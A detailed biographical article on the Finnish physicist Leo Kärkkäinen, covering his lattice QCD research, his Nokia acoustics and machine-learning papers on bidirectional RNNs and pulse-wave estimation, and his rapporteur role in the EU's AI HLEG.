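# Leo Kärkkäinen: physicist, Nokia researcher and member of the EU expert group on AI

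## Career: from theoretical physics to Nokia, Huawei and a professorship

Leo Kärkkäinen is a Finnish theoretical physicist who left academic research in 1996 for the phone maker Nokia, where he stayed for about 25 years and moved from handset acoustics to machine learning. People outside his field are most likely to know him as a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), the European Commission's panel that wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI. He later worked for the Chinese technology company Huawei and, in 2023, became professor of embedded systems in Kuopio, in eastern Finland.

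Most of the dates come from a curriculum vitae that the University of Eastern Finland, his latest known employer, printed under the interview *Intelligent elements will be part of our society in the future*. The curriculum vitae is more or less his own account, as are the speaker biographies from his Nokia years. His physics research is easier to check because he published it.

### Quarks and gluons on a grid

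Kärkkäinen received his doctorate from the University of Helsinki in 1990. His subject was the quark-gluon plasma, the hot matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. Protons and neutrons consist of quarks bound together by gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. In ordinary matter, quarks never occur alone. At around two trillion degrees, quarks and gluons instead form a shared plasma, which turned into protons and neutrons as the early universe cooled.

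Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, covers both states, but its equations are very hard to solve near the transition between them. Physicists usually start from particles that don't interact and then add the force as a series of ever smaller corrections, but here the force is too strong for that. Blum, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (1994) gave this reason in *The beta function and equation of state for QCD with two flavors of quarks* for using a lattice simulation, which replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. A small matrix on each link between neighbouring points represents the gluon field. A computer generates many field configurations, roughly in proportion to their probability under the theory, and averages the quantity of interest over them. The grid spacing and the number of steps in the time direction together set the temperature.

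The grid is an artefact, so a careful physicist repeats the calculation on a finer one and checks whether the answer settles. People also trusted the method because the grid could be refined this way. In *Quark Gluon Plasma in Numerical Simulations of Lattice QCD*, DeTar called the method's results the most reliable basis for understanding the plasma, since physicists can refine the grid indefinitely.

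One quantity Kärkkäinen computed this way was the interface tension, the energy needed per unit area to form a boundary between two phases. When water freezes, such a boundary separates the ice from the remaining liquid. If the plasma turned into ordinary matter as abruptly, a similar boundary formed there. Kärkkäinen published on interface tension from 1988, with the Finnish physicists Keijo Kajantie and Kari Rummukainen among others, and returned to it during his 1992–1994 postdoc at the University of Arizona in Tucson.

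In the Tucson years Iwasaki, Kanaya and colleagues, in *Interface Tension in Quenched QCD*, a paper with Kärkkäinen as one of five authors, extracted the tension from very long simulations by the QCDPAX collaboration. The longest had more than a million iterations. For each field configuration they had a number, the Polyakov loop, which is close to zero in the ordinary phase and larger in the plasma. Near the transition temperature the simulated matter wanders between the two phases, so a histogram of this number has two peaks. The valley between the peaks contains the rare moments when both phases share the box, with walls between them. The more a wall costs, the deeper the valley:

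$$\frac{\sigma}{T_c^3} \approx -\frac{N_t^2}{2N_xN_y}\,\log\frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

Here σ is the tension, T_c is the transition temperature, p_min is the height of the valley floor and p_max is the height of the peaks. N_x and N_y are the side lengths of the wall in grid points, and N_t is the number of grid steps in time. The 2 is needed because the opposite faces of the simulated box are joined, so a mixed state needs two walls.

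After corrections for the limited size of the box, the right-hand side came to 0.0292 ± 0.0022 with four time steps and 0.0218 ± 0.0033 with six. The two values differ slightly, though they would agree on a fine enough grid. However, one combination of the tension with the latent heat (the energy that the change of phase releases) held steady, and that combination determines how the early universe would have changed phase. Iwasaki and colleagues used it to estimate that the plasma cooled about 0.06 percent below the transition temperature before the change was complete, and that bubbles of ordinary matter formed some 22 millimetres apart. The resulting unevenness in matter could have affected how the light elements formed.

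They also warned that these numbers should be applied to cosmology very cautiously. "Quenched" in the title means that the simulation had gluons but no quarks, and quarks might change the character of the transition completely. *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, a 2006 lattice study with realistic quark masses, found no true phase transition in the early universe, only a rapid and smooth crossover. A crossover has no separate phases and no bubbles, so the 22 millimetres apply only to a hypothetical universe with gluons and no quarks. According to *Twenty-five Years of Lattice Gauge Theory* (2010), light quarks with about half their actual mass would have been enough to make the universe change phase abruptly.

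The 1994 paper added two kinds of quarks. Blum and colleagues wanted to calculate the plasma's equation of state, its pressure and energy density at each temperature, which physicists need to recognise the plasma when they collide heavy nuclei. A single simulation gives the rate at which the pressure changes with the strength of the force or the mass of the quarks, but not the pressure itself, so the group ran simulations at many settings and added up the changes. They also simulated a cold system at each setting and subtracted the result. The answers matched whether they added up the changes by varying the force strength or the quark mass.

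The absolute numbers were less reliable, because the grid alone can inflate the energy density by about half. Quarks and gluons that do not interact should have an energy density of 12.2 times the fourth power of the temperature. On a grid with only four time steps, the figure for the same free particles rises to 18.1, close to what the group measured for the real plasma. Blum and colleagues presented the work largely as a test of methods. Most of Kärkkäinen's physics papers likewise report large supercomputer computations by small groups, who put much of their effort into finding out how far the grid had distorted the answer.

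### A universe that would not come out right

His first post after the doctorate, in Bielefeld, Germany, from 1990 to 1992, included more ambitious work on quantum gravity. He told the University of Eastern Finland that as a student he had been taken with the Theory of Everything, a single quantum theory of all the known forces. Gravity is the force that does not fit into such a theory. In Einstein's theory, gravity is the shape of space and time, so a quantum theory of gravity has to average over shapes, whereas lattice QCD averages over fields on a fixed grid.

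Kärkkäinen does not name the method in the interview, but his description fits what physicists call dynamical triangulation. The computer builds a universe from identical four-dimensional blocks, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles, and repeatedly reglues them at random. The resulting universe may not be four-dimensional itself. Physicists find its effective dimension by measuring how quickly the number of blocks grows with distance from a starting point.

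Kärkkäinen recalled that a universe containing only gravity had two outcomes. In one, every location is next to every other and the number of dimensions is unlimited. In the other, where gravity is weaker, the universe is mostly one-dimensional, like a thread. He and his colleagues hoped that adding simple matter would bring it closer to the familiar three dimensions of space and one of time. It changed nothing, which he said "put an end to my efforts to solve the biggest question."

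A 1991 preprint by Zdzisław Burda, Jerzy Jurkiewicz and Kärkkäinen about a Potts model on a randomly triangulated surface probably belongs to this attempt. *3d quantum gravity coupled to matter* cites it. A Potts model is a very simple model of matter in which each site takes one of a few states and neighbouring sites tend to be in the same state. The link to Bielefeld is inferred from the date and subject, and the surface has two dimensions, not four.

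Burda and Jurkiewicz later did the four-dimensional version without him. Ambjørn, Burda and colleagues simulated universes of up to about 9,000 blocks in *4d quantum gravity coupled to matter*, giving each block either a spin that points up or down or a simple field. Matter and geometry clearly affected each other only at the point where the spins were about to line up, and the transition between the crumpled and the stretched-out universe looked the same as before. So the failure Kärkkäinen describes was not limited to one program. But universes this small cannot settle what gravity does at larger scales, and Ambjørn and colleagues saw signs that size was affecting their results.

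After Tucson he spent 1995 and 1996 in Copenhagen. Since 1995 he has also held the title of docent in theoretical physics at Helsinki, a Finnish qualification roughly equivalent to adjunct professor.

### From quarks to loudspeakers

Kärkkäinen's own explanation for leaving physics is that having children made him want to do something of practical use. When an opening came he returned to Finland and joined Nokia Research Center, the company's research arm. The curriculum vitae dates this to 1996, and so does a speaker biography for the RTO Innovation Summit. In an interview of 2011 the company's blog, Nokia Conversations, had him arriving "16 years ago", which would make it 1995. The later date fits better with the post in Copenhagen. These are his positions at the company:

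| Years | Position at Nokia |
|---|---|
| 1996–2007 | Senior research engineer, project manager and principal scientist; manager of the electroacoustics group (2001–2004); technology expert in mechanics and integration (2005–2006) |
| 2007–2009 | Research fellow and "Chief Visionary", Nokia Research Center |
| 2009–2014 | Distinguished scientist, Media Technologies Laboratory |
| 2014–2018 | Distinguished research leader, emerging technologies and digital health; leader of the Predictive Health Analytics team (2016–2018) |
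| 2018–2020 | Bell Labs Fellow and research group leader; co-lead of the Chief AI Office (2018–2019) |

His first task was to write simulation tools for the sound of phones. A phone's loudspeaker is tiny and sits in a cramped case, and designers want to know how it will sound before it is built. Kärkkäinen has not said in detail what he brought over from QCD, but in both fields the equations for the real system cannot be solved with pen and paper. Researchers instead divide space into small pieces, have a computer solve for all of them together, and check that the answer does not depend on how they divided the space. The physics of sound in a phone is much simpler, because it obeys an ordinary wave equation and requires no averaging over random fields. According to the University of Eastern Finland, Nokia still uses the tools.

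Good sound also requires software in the phone for compression, echo removal and noise control. Working on this software led Kärkkäinen to embedded systems, the field of his later professorships. An embedded system is a computer built into a device to run it. He gives the example of a blood pressure monitor. The old mechanical kind needs a trained operator, while one with a computer inside can be used at home. The programmer has to fit everything into the processor the device has. For 3D audio, his group worked with the University of Kuopio, which is now part of the University of Eastern Finland.

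Alongside the simulations, he worked out exact formulas for idealised loudspeakers, mostly with the acoustician Tim Mellow. *On the Sound Field of a Membrane in an Infinite Baffle* (Kärkkäinen and Mellow, 2005) deals with a stretched membrane set in an infinite wall. The membrane and the air push on each other, so the equations for both have to be solved together. People who write simulations can test their programs against exact answers for simple shapes like this.

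The partnership continued for years after he left Nokia. In 2024, Mellow and Kärkkäinen published two papers on elliptical disks in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *On the sound field of a resilient elliptical disk* derives formulas for a disk without mass or stiffness driven by an even pressure, an idealised version of an electrostatic loudspeaker. *On the sound field of an oscillating elliptical disk in free space*, published a few months later, does the same for a rigid disk with no wall around it.

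### Graphene, foresight and health

Kärkkäinen's interests widened along with Nokia's. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick that is strong, flexible, transparent and a very good conductor. According to an interview on CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, Nokia had worked on it since 2006, including its use in flexible films, transistors, sensors and batteries. According to Nokia Conversations (2011), the company had joined the EU's Graphene Flagship programme and expected the material to change electronics. Kärkkäinen says "we" wanted flexible electronics for flexible devices. There is no record of how much of the graphene research he did himself. Asked in 2011 about Morph, Nokia's concept for a phone that folds into any shape, he said the one obstacle was heat, which thin, flexible electronics produce a lot of.

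By then much of his job was working out which technologies Nokia should prepare for. He sat on the chief executive's technology council from 2009 to 2011 and on the chief technology officer's from 2012 to 2014. His advice, and whether anyone followed it, is not public.

He traces his move into AI to the problem of ease of use, because a device that is simple to operate needs a lot of intelligence inside. He went from user interfaces to machine learning, satellite images, robotics and medicine. Nokia was looking for new business in health at the time, and his Predictive Health Analytics team was part of that effort. The team continued its medical work at Bell Labs, the American laboratory Nokia had acquired in 2016, where researchers also used AI to tune 5G networks. His machine-learning papers and his appointment to the AI HLEG date from this final period at Nokia.

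The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* is headed "Chief AI Officer", but its text describes Kärkkäinen as co-leader of that function, which matches his curriculum vitae. The RTO Innovation Summit biography credits him with more than 80 academic papers and more than 20 granted patents. This count dates from his Bell Labs years and isn't supported by a list.

### Aalto, Huawei and Kuopio

From 2018 to 2022 Kärkkäinen was also a part-time professor of practice at Aalto University, near Helsinki, a post for people with experience outside academia. His field was embedded systems in biomedical technologies. He was on leave for the last two years. In 2021 he became Chief AI Expert at Huawei, in a unit abbreviated as PACD in his curriculum vitae, and stayed until 1 August 2023. The University of Eastern Finland describes his job there as a continuation of his work on the ethical and legal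 side of AI, but doesn't name any project.

A month later he started in Kuopio as professor of embedded systems, on a fixed term from 1 September 2023 to 30 August 2025. He said he has always liked teaching because one learns a lot in the process. The only publications on his university profile are the two loudspeaker papers with Mellow.

His position since August 2025 is uncertain. On 28 August 2026, his University of Eastern Finland staff profile still listed him as a professor in the Department of Technical Physics, with an e-mail address and a telephone number. The Finnish version of the profile gave the same title in October 2025. Neither version gives dates for the post. The university may have renewed his contract, or the page may be out of date.

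## Machine-learning research at Nokia: gaps in sequences and blood flow

Two papers best illustrate Kärkkäinen's machine-learning research at Nokia. In 2015 he and five colleagues worked on restoring missing pieces of text and music. In 2019 he and two colleagues at Bell Labs studied whether a light sensor on the skin could reveal how stiff a person's arteries are. He was not the first author of either paper.

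### Filling a gap from both sides

The best guess for a missing piece of text depends on what comes before and after it. In *Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks as Generative Models* (2015), Berglund, Raiko and colleagues looked for a way to use both sides. Kärkkäinen is the fourth of six authors, three of whom worked at Aalto University and three, including him, at Nokia Labs. The paper doesn't list each author's contribution, so his is unknown.

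The team used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory of what they have read. The memory is a list of numbers, and the network updates it at every step:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here x_t is the input at step t, for example a character, and h_t is the memory after that step. Training adjusts the numbers in W_h, W_x and b. The function tanh keeps every number in the memory between −1 and 1. The network uses the memory to compute a probability for each possible next character. Multiplying the probabilities of the characters in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a one-way network is a proper probability model and can easily generate new text. It is less useful for filling a gap in the middle of a text. In "the ___ barked all night", it has to predict the animal before it has processed "barked".

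A bidirectional RNN adds a second memory that runs backwards from the end of the sequence. The prediction for each position combines the forward memory of everything before it with the backward memory of everything after it. In the usual design, the network also receives the character at that position as input. Berglund and colleagues removed that connection because otherwise the network could copy the answer.

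However, the predictions of a bidirectional network no longer multiply into a probability. Suppose a language has only two texts, "aa" and "bb", which are equally common. A one-way network gives the first letter a probability of ½ and the second, which has to match, a probability of 1. Each text gets ½, and the total is 1, as it must be for probabilities. A bidirectional network predicts each letter from the other one, so it gives both letters a probability of 1. Each text then gets 1 × 1, and the total is 2.

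Berglund and colleagues proposed two ways around this. One comes from generative stochastic networks (GSN), which learn to repair damaged data. A program erases one position, draws a replacement from the network's probabilities and repeats this at other positions. After many rounds, each text appears with a stable frequency, and these frequencies define the model's probabilities. A computer can sample from these probabilities even though nobody can write them as a formula.

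To fill a gap this way, the program first puts random characters into it. It then picks one position in the gap and redraws it, using the text on both sides and the current guesses for the rest of the gap. The team used gaps of five characters and 100 draws, or 20 per character. Lattice physicists use related methods to generate field configurations, so the idea would have been familiar to Kärkkäinen, although the paper does not credit it to him.

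The other way comes from the neural autoregressive distribution estimator (NADE), which fills each position only once. All five positions start with a marker for "missing", and the program draws a character for each in turn, in random order. Each prediction uses only the characters already there, so multiplying the predictions gives a proper probability again, as in a one-way network. This takes five steps instead of a hundred. The network has to handle half-filled gaps, so the team marked five characters in every 25 of the training text as a gap and hid between one and five of them.

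An ordinary one-way network can also fill gaps, using Bayes' theorem. The program tries every possible character in a position and computes how probable each one makes the rest of the text. It then draws a character at random, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats this many times for each position. This works for text, where the team's alphabet had 96 characters, but is infeasible for piano music, where any combination of 88 keys can sound at once. Every time step would then have 2^88 candidates, or about 3 followed by 26 zeros.

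The team trained the text networks on two gigabytes of English Wikipedia and tested them on new passages. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the correct five characters, and lower is better. If the logarithm is the natural one, as the size of the figures suggests, the scores translate into these typical odds of producing exactly the right characters:

| Method | Score on Wikipedia gaps | Typical odds |
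|---|---|---|
| One-way network, ignoring the text after the gap | 5.79 | 1 in 330 |
| NADE (two training variants) | 4.86–4.88 | 1 in 130 |
| GSN | 4.60 | 1 in 100 |
| One-way network with Bayes' theorem | 4.37 | 1 in 80 |

So both new methods were much better than ignoring the text after the gap, and a little worse than the slow Bayesian method. Many gaps have several plausible fillings, but the score counts only the original one, which may make the odds look poor. Some fillings were wrong, though. In one passage NADE produced "They series also featured", where GSN correctly produced "The series also featured".

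The results on music were weaker. Berglund and colleagues used four collections and removed five time steps at a time. GSN narrowly beat the one-way network on all four, scoring 38.8 against 38.9 on the piano collection. NADE was clearly better than the one-way network on one collection, where its better variant scored 34.7 against 37.6, and slightly worse on two. The music tests show that the new methods can run where the Bayesian one cannot, but what came after the gap helped much less in music than on Wikipedia. This may be because the model treats the 88 keys as independent of each other within a time step, although the notes of a chord are not. The team named this as a weakness of the model.

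Small differences in the text scores also deserve little weight. Training took about eight weeks of computing time on graphics processors, so the team did not repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary. It tested the Bayesian method on only 1,000 gaps, compared with 50,000 for the new methods. Both kinds of network had about the same number of adjustable parameters, and the team left open which would perform better if each had its ideal size.

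The paper is now mostly of historical interest because transformers have largely replaced RNNs for filling gaps in text. Transformers are networks that relate all positions of a sequence to each other directly. Some predict hidden words from the context on both sides, and others take the text before and after the gap as input and generate the missing text from left to right.

### Reading stiffness from the timing of the pulse

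By 2019 Kärkkäinen was at Bell Labs, working on blood flow. Arteries stiffen with age and disease, which strains the heart, the brain and other organs. Doctors can measure the stiffness of the aorta, the large artery that leaves the heart, with ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, but both require a clinic and a trained operator. In *Pulse transit time estimation of aortic pulse wave velocity and blood pressure*, Huttunen, Kärkkäinen and Lindholm (2019) asked how much could be learned from a simple wearable sensor instead.

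The journal printed each author's role, so Kärkkäinen's part in this study is clearer. According to Huttunen, Kärkkäinen and Lindholm, he helped conceive the study and analyse the results, administered and supervised the project, and edited the text. Janne Huttunen wrote the software and the first draft.

Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave along the arteries, and the wave travels faster when their walls are stiff. Its speed is the pulse wave velocity (PWV), and the time it takes between two places is the pulse transit time:

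$$\text{pulse wave velocity} = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{pulse transit time}}$$

If the wave covers 0.5 metres in 62.5 milliseconds, its velocity is 8 metres per second. If it needs only 50 milliseconds, the velocity is 10 metres per second. A standard formula for an ideal elastic tube shows what this means for the wall. Barvik, Černý and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse Wave Velocity Estimation in a Controlled In Vitro Vascular Model*, used it for artificial arteries made of silicone:

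$$\text{PWV} = \sqrt{\frac{E\,W}{\rho\,d}}$$

E is the stiffness of the wall material, W the thickness of the wall, ρ the density of the fluid and d the inner diameter of the tube. The speed is proportional to the square root of E, so an increase from 8 to 10 metres per second means that the material is about 56 percent stiffer, if nothing else has changed. The timing differs by only 12.5 milliseconds, so the measurement has to be precise.

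Photoplethysmography (PPG) can detect when the wave arrives. The sensor shines light into the skin and records how much of it the blood absorbs, which changes as the artery swells. Smartwatches measure the pulse this way. The wave starts when the aortic valve opens, which is harder to detect and can require ultrasound or a heart-sound recorder. Researchers therefore often time the wave from the sharp spike in an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity. But the valve opens a little after the spike, and the delay varies.

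### Five thousand people who do not exist

To test such a method properly, researchers need measurements from a large and varied group of people, which are expensive to collect. Huttunen and colleagues simulated the people instead, an approach they took from earlier work by Marie Willemet and others. Their simulator has a heart with four chambers and valves, the larger arteries and veins, and simplified models for the small vessels. It treats each large vessel as a straight elastic tube in which two equations hold:

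$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial (AU)}{\partial x}$$

$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial U}{\partial t} + U\frac{\partial U}{\partial x}\right) = \frac{f}{A} - \frac{\partial p}{\partial x}$$

A is the cross-section of the vessel at position x and time t, U is the speed of the blood, p the pressure and f the friction. The first equation describes the conservation of blood, so a stretch of artery widens if more blood flows into it than out. The second equation is Newton's law, in which pressure differences and friction change the speed of the blood. A third relation, between pressure and cross-section, includes the stiffness of the vessel wall. The computer divides each vessel into short pieces and solves the equations in tiny time steps. Kärkkäinen had used much the same method to study quarks and the sound of phones.

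To create a population of virtual subjects, the team randomly varied the length, width and stiffness of the vessels, the heart rate, the strength of the heartbeat and other properties. It ran the simulator 9,986 times and discarded every case with implausible blood pressure or too strong an echo of the wave where the aorta divides. That left 5,222 virtual subjects for training. The team generated another 943 separately for testing.

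From each subject's simulated PPG signal, the team took the timings of up to four points: the foot of the pulse (where it begins to rise), its steepest point, its peak and a small notch on the way down. The program then had to predict four quantities from these timings and the heart rate: PWV in the aorta, diastolic blood pressure (the lowest between beats), systolic blood pressure (the highest during a beat) and stroke volume (the amount of blood the heart pumps per beat).

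For the prediction they used Gaussian process regression. It starts from the assumption that subjects with similar timings also have similar arteries. The method first fits a simple linear trend and then corrects it with the training subjects, giving most weight to those whose timings are closest to the new case. This formula sets how quickly the similarity k fades with the distance r between two sets of timings:

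$$k = \sigma^2\,(1+\sqrt{3}\,r)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r}$$

Here σ² sets the overall size of the corrections. Training also finds a separate scale for each timing, so that an uninformative timing counts for little in the distance. The method estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The team got similar results with a quite different kind of regression, so the choice of method mattered little here.

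The full results are in the appendix of the preprint, *Improving pulse transit time estimation of aortic pulse wave velocity* (2019). They are correlations between predicted and true values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. With the sensor on the left carotid artery, in the neck, they were:

| Quantity | Heart rate alone | Foot of the pulse alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
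| Aortic pulse wave velocity | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Stroke volume | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

The result for aortic PWV is the strongest. Heart rate doesn't help predict it, so the information comes from the timings, and the foot and peak alone reach 0.90. For stroke volume, the timings add almost nothing to heart rate. The estimate of diastolic pressure also depends mainly on heart rate, although the timings improve it. For systolic pressure, the correlation given in the abstract is above 0.75, but the best result given in the discussion is 0.75.

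The neck is an awkward place to wear a sensor, but its left side gave better results than the other sites. For aortic PWV, the best combination reached 0.84 at the femoral artery in the upper thigh and 0.79 on the right side of the neck. At the left wrist, where people wear watches, it reached 0.73, while the foot of the pulse alone reached only 0.33. The wave spends much of its travel time to the wrist in the arteries of the arm, whose stiffness also varies. All these figures depend on knowing exactly when the aortic valve opened. With the ECG spike as the starting point instead, the best result from the left side of the neck fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

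### Why the simulated accuracy is a limit

Huttunen and colleagues called their study a theoretical assessment under "rather ideal circumstances", and warned that the results might not carry over to the real world. Their model leaves out breathing, gravity and the baroreceptors, the pressure sensors the body uses to regulate blood pressure. It represents healthy people, so the results may not hold for patients with heart disease. They also admitted that some of the ranges they used to generate the virtual subjects were subjective.

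The most important limitation is that the same simulator produced both the training subjects and the test subjects. If it models real arteries wrongly, both groups share the error and the test cannot reveal it. The team computed the test subjects with finer time steps, which guards against numerical mistakes. But finer steps cannot add physiology that the simulator leaves out, just as a finer grid could not add the quarks missing from the "quenched" simulations of Kärkkäinen's physics years. The figures show how much the timings could reveal if the body worked like the simulator and the sensor had no noise, not how accurate a real device would be.

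A year later, in *Deep learning for prediction of cardiac indices from photoplethysmographic waveform*, Huttunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2020) applied deep learning to the PPG waveform itself, again using a virtual database for training.

Models trained on simulated people can work on real ones. In *Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers*, a study from Apple and ETH Zürich, Manduchi, Wehenkel and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 80,000 virtual subjects and tested it on surgical patients. Using pressure waves from an artery in the wrist, it tracked changes in cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute, with a correlation above 0.7 in most patients. Results with PPG were worse, and the team suspected the step that turns simulated pressure into a simulated PPG signal. They did not test blood pressure or PWV. A later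 study of the same approach, *Impact of Multiple Non-Invasive Biosignals on Cardiovascular Biomarker Estimation via Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), reports better estimates when PPG is combined with pressure waves and with the tiny recoil of the body at each heartbeat.

Barvik and colleagues used a pump and silicone tubes instead of a simulator to study pulse wave velocity (PWV). Their estimates agreed well with the measured velocity, but they too described the work as a laboratory step that still needs validation in living people.

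### Blood pressure from real PPG signals

Methods for estimating blood pressure have had much larger tests on real patients, with sobering results. Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis*, compared 17 models on recordings from surgery. Their baseline ignored the signal and always predicted the median pressure of the training patients. For new patients, its average error was 14.87 mmHg for systolic and 9.43 mmHg for diastolic pressure. The best models reduced these errors by only about 17 percent. Gaussian process regression, the method of the 2019 paper, this time used features of the pulse shape and came close to the best models, with errors of 12.90 and 8.15 mmHg.

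Results from intensive care were similar. In *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram*, Moulaeifard, Aston and colleagues (2026) used blood pressure data from 2,391 patients. Their better model had an average error of 16.13 mmHg for systolic pressure, against 19.06 for always predicting the median, and 8.70 against 10.09 for diastolic. An individual systolic estimate could easily be 40 mmHg too high or too low, enough to make a healthy reading look like severe hypertension. They concluded that estimating blood pressure from PPG alone with these techniques is "currently unreliable". But the same signal gave the heart rate to within about one beat per minute on average, and it detected atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, with high accuracy.

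Neither benchmark directly tests the 2019 method, because the models had only the PPG signal and no starting time for the wave. But the intensive-care results cast doubt on one of the 2019 findings. Among the virtual subjects, heart rate alone predicted diastolic pressure with a correlation of 0.85, which would cut the typical error from always guessing the median by almost half. The intensive-care model could estimate heart rate almost perfectly from the signal, but its diastolic error was only 14 percent lower than that from guessing the median. Severely ill patients are hard to predict, but the link between heart rate and diastolic pressure is probably also much weaker in real people than in the simulator, which has no baroreceptors to adjust one when the other changes.

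Models estimate blood pressure more accurately when they can learn from other readings from the same patient. In the surgical benchmark, this lowered the best model's systolic error to 7.99 mmHg, compared with 10.72 mmHg for always predicting the patient's median. For diastolic pressure, the best model's error was 5.09 mmHg, only slightly better than the median's 5.78 mmHg, and most models did worse than the median.

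## In the European Commission's expert group on AI, 2018–2020

In the spring of 2018 the European Commission sought outside experts to advise it on artificial intelligence. It received nearly 500 applications and in June appointed 52 people, including Kärkkäinen, to the expert group known as the AI HLEG. The members came from universities, companies and civil society, according to the Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

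In its first year, the group had to write two documents: ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment for the EU and its member states. It also steered the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, explained in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that expert groups cannot make binding rules and that the Commission decides for itself what to do with their reports.

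*europa.eu AI* (2018), a blog's copy of the Commission's member list, identifies Kärkkäinen as "Leader of Deep Learning Research Group, Nokia Bell Labs". It also lists the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Google researcher Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the transformer. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia who by then chaired the boards of a packaging company and a media company.

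The Commission extended the mandate by a year in 2019, and it ended in July 2020. By then the group had produced four documents, which the European Commission calls its deliverables:

| Published | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | Seven requirements for AI systems |
| June 2019 | Policy and Investment Recommendations | 33 recommendations to the EU and its member states |
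| July 2020 | Assessment List for Trustworthy AI | A checklist with which organisations can test their own systems |
| July 2020 | Sectoral Considerations | How to apply the recommendations in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing |

### Rapporteur for a subject few members wanted

Kärkkäinen attended the first meeting in Brussels on 27 June 2018, according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). The members discussed ethics in small groups, then policy in different ones. The minutes summarise these discussions without naming the speakers, so his contributions that day are unknown.

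His role first appears in the slides for the group's October meeting in Helsinki, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018). By then the Commission had divided the writing among twelve sub-groups, four for the guidelines and eight for the recommendations. The slides list "Leo & Françoise" as the rapporteurs for "Public Side Impact". They give only first names, but these are presumably Kärkkäinen and the data-mining consultant Françoise Soulié Fogelman, the only Leo and Françoise on the member list.

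At the group's September workshop, a rapporteur took notes on a discussion and reported the results to everyone else, according to the European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018). From October, the rapporteurs led their sub-groups and had to deliver a section of text. The slides list 21 people as rapporteurs, two for each sub-group, with a few serving twice.

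The Commission's officials wrote on one slide that Kärkkäinen and Soulié Fogelman's subject, the public side, had attracted "only low interest" so far, "even though crucial topic". They had the same complaint about the sub-group on citizen engagement. These were the only two sub-groups without a break-out session in Helsinki, and neither appears among the reports due the next day. All sub-groups had to deliver a first draft by 21 October, less than two weeks later. They could ask the consulting firms McKinsey and Accenture for help with fact-finding.

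The session on the subject was held in Brussels a month later. The agenda for 8 November, also titled *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), lists "Public Impact (Françoise & Leo)" for three hours in the afternoon, while five other sub-groups met. Soulié Fogelman had already spent the morning in the same room, as co-rapporteur for data and infrastructure.

In the European Commission's slides for that day, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), officials were still asking for more written contributions and told every member to join the core writing teams of two sub-groups. The first draft of the recommendations was due on 3 December. It is not known how many people joined Kärkkäinen's team, and the November agenda is the latest known record of his role as rapporteur.

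### What the group proposed for the public sector

The group kept the subject and made it a chapter of its Policy and Investment Recommendations, published on 26 June 2019. Jenkins (2019) went through the chapter's four recommendations in detail in *EU agency calls for 'human-centric' AI in public service*.

One is about services. The group said public authorities should offer digital services that work across borders and are easy to use, with a single point of contact that could be a conversational program. These services should be available to everyone, including people with little money or limited abilities. Anyone who deals with an AI-based service should be able to reach a human being when it goes wrong or on request. The group added that AI should not become a reason to cut services or worsen the human contact in them.

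The group also recommended treating government as a platform on which others can build. Authorities hold large amounts of data, much of it on paper or in incompatible formats. The group wanted them to digitise it, train their staff to handle it and give developers access to databases that contain no personal information. It also proposed that authorities' contracts with companies could oblige the companies to hand back data for others to use. A firm that runs a city's buses, for instance, collects traffic data that the city may never see. According to Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* (2019), the data must be of general public interest and must not be proprietary to the company.

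The group also wanted governments to spend part of their procurement money on innovative AI, check the risks before buying, and accept only systems that are lawful, ethical and robust. These conditions would work without a new law, because suppliers would have to meet them to win a contract, but they would not affect AI that governments do not buy.

The last recommendation concerns the rights of people subject to an authority's decisions. Anyone significantly affected by an AI-informed decision should be told how the authority used data and algorithms, and be given an explanation of the decision. But access to one's own data is not enough to discover bias. Someone refused a benefit may find every entry in their file correct, even though people with otherwise similar files received the money. The group therefore asked for methods of comparing decisions, and for public funding of tools that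 individuals and civil society organisations could use to challenge an authority. It also called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals with AI, and for strict rules on surveillance in the name of national security.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from Kärkkäinen's sub-group. The sub-group worked on the same subject, but some of the ideas predate it. At the first meeting in June 2018, members had already suggested using public procurement to obtain good data and AI systems, and pooling public-sector data. At the September workshop, participants asked for public data to be open so that small companies could build on it. The proposals on data also overlap with the work of Soulié Fogelman's other sub-group.

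More than six months then passed between the deadline for the draft and publication, so others had plenty of time to rewrite it. The European Commission's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists only the AI HLEG as the author. Kärkkäinen probably helped start the chapter, but no sentence in it can be credited to him alone.

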